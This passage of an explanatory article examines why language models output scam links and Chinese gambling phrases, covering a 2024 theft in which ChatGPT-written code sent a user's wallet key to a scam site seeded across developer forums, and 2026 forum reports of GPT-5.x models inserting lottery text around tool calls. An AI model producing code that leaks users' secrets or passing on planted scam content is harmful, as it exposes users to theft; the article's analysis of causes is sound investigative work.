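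The models had no web pages to read, so they must have either learned the links in training or guessed them. A web address is much easier to guess than a phone number. Scammers register domain names that sound like real services, and a model that invents a plausible address may produce one of them. Many of the links lead to sites that scammers own, and the test doesn't show whether the models learned of those sites from spam on reputable ones.

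A theft in November 2024 shows how a scam link can reach a model through websites that programmers trust. A user asked ChatGPT for a program to buy a cryptocurrency, and the program it wrote sent the private key of the user's digital wallet to a scam site. Within 30 minutes, the thieves had taken about $2,500. They had spread instructions for their fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman.

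The two research teams explain this case differently. Luo and colleagues attribute the code to ChatGPT Search, which OpenAI had released the month before. Chen, Saba and colleagues use the case to introduce their study of links that models produce without search. The case is poor evidence for either explanation unless someone establishes whether ChatGPT searched the web during the conversation.

### Gambling phrases that nobody asked for

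In 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's models had added Chinese gambling or pornography phrases to unrelated work. Their posts on OpenAI's forum include samples of the output, and some name the model and its settings.

In the thread *Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format*, a developer describes a telephone assistant that ran on GPT-5.2. On 23 January the model wrote a correct command to save a caller's phone number, then added two unrelated Chinese characters. Other additions included the name of a gambling platform and fragments of Thai, Georgian and Armenian. The developer had set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable token at each step, so random sampling probably did not cause the additions.

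In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported that OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, had written gambling phrases into code. Another user posted a log from 20 February in which GPT-5.3-Codex added a lottery phrase to a message in Japanese. The second user saw the problem only in long conversations, and an older Codex model did the same task without it.

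Most of the phrases appear around tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to run other programs. In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a developer reports that a version of GPT-5.2 printed the names of lottery sites instead of carrying out a tool call, with no web search involved. The problem stopped when the developer removed two settings, one of which limited the number of tool calls to zero. *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* contains similar reports from two developers about GPT-5.4 in products that customers were already using.

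Retrieval can't explain the spam in answers given without search, but those answers don't prove that the models read gambling spam in pretraining. OpenAI's vocabulary includes the polluted tokens that Zhang and colleagues labelled, so a model can print a whole lottery slogan by choosing one wrong token, even if the slogan never appeared in its training text. The Thai, Georgian and Armenian fragments fit this explanation, since they suggest that the models were producing rare tokens of many kinds. The long runs of lottery names are better evidence of training on spam, because a model could have learned from spam pages that such names follow one another.

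The vocabulary can't be the whole cause. GPT-4.1 has the same polluted tokens as GPT-4o, but the developer of the telephone assistant never saw GPT-4.1 make this mistake. GPT-5.2 may differ in its training or in the software that runs it.

Nobody has published how often this happens. The forum has only a handful of threads about it, and a few developers wrote most of the detailed posts. In *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, someone replies that the problem is common and also affects Gemini, but gives no data.

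### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's support staff asked the forum users for logs and request numbers but did not give a cause in the thread. The closest thing to an official explanation, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), predates the gambling reports. It describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints about the agent and found a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts a model's next token to those that a required format allows. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model was trained on and sometimes made it switch languages mid-sentence. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

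A similar fault could explain the gambling phrases. If the software blocks the token that the model would normally choose, the model has to choose another, which could be a polluted one. This would also fit the case in which the developer had set the limit on tool calls to zero. But the team's example switches from English to Korean and does not involve gambling. OpenAI also said in October 2025 that a fix would arrive within days, so this explanation would require a new fault or a failed fix to account for the 2026 cases.

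Strange words can also come from later stages of training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often, starting with GPT-5.1. It traces the increase to the incentives that shape a model's behaviour in training, rather than to web pages about goblins.

None of these explanations includes the amount of spam in OpenAI's training data or how the company filters it. The GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's safety work, describes a training method based on whether an answer is safe instead of whether the user means harm. That method applies to the model's answers, so it wouldn't remove casino text from the pretraining data. OpenAI could test the training explanation by searching its pretraining data for the lottery phrases in the developers' logs, but outsiders can't search that data.
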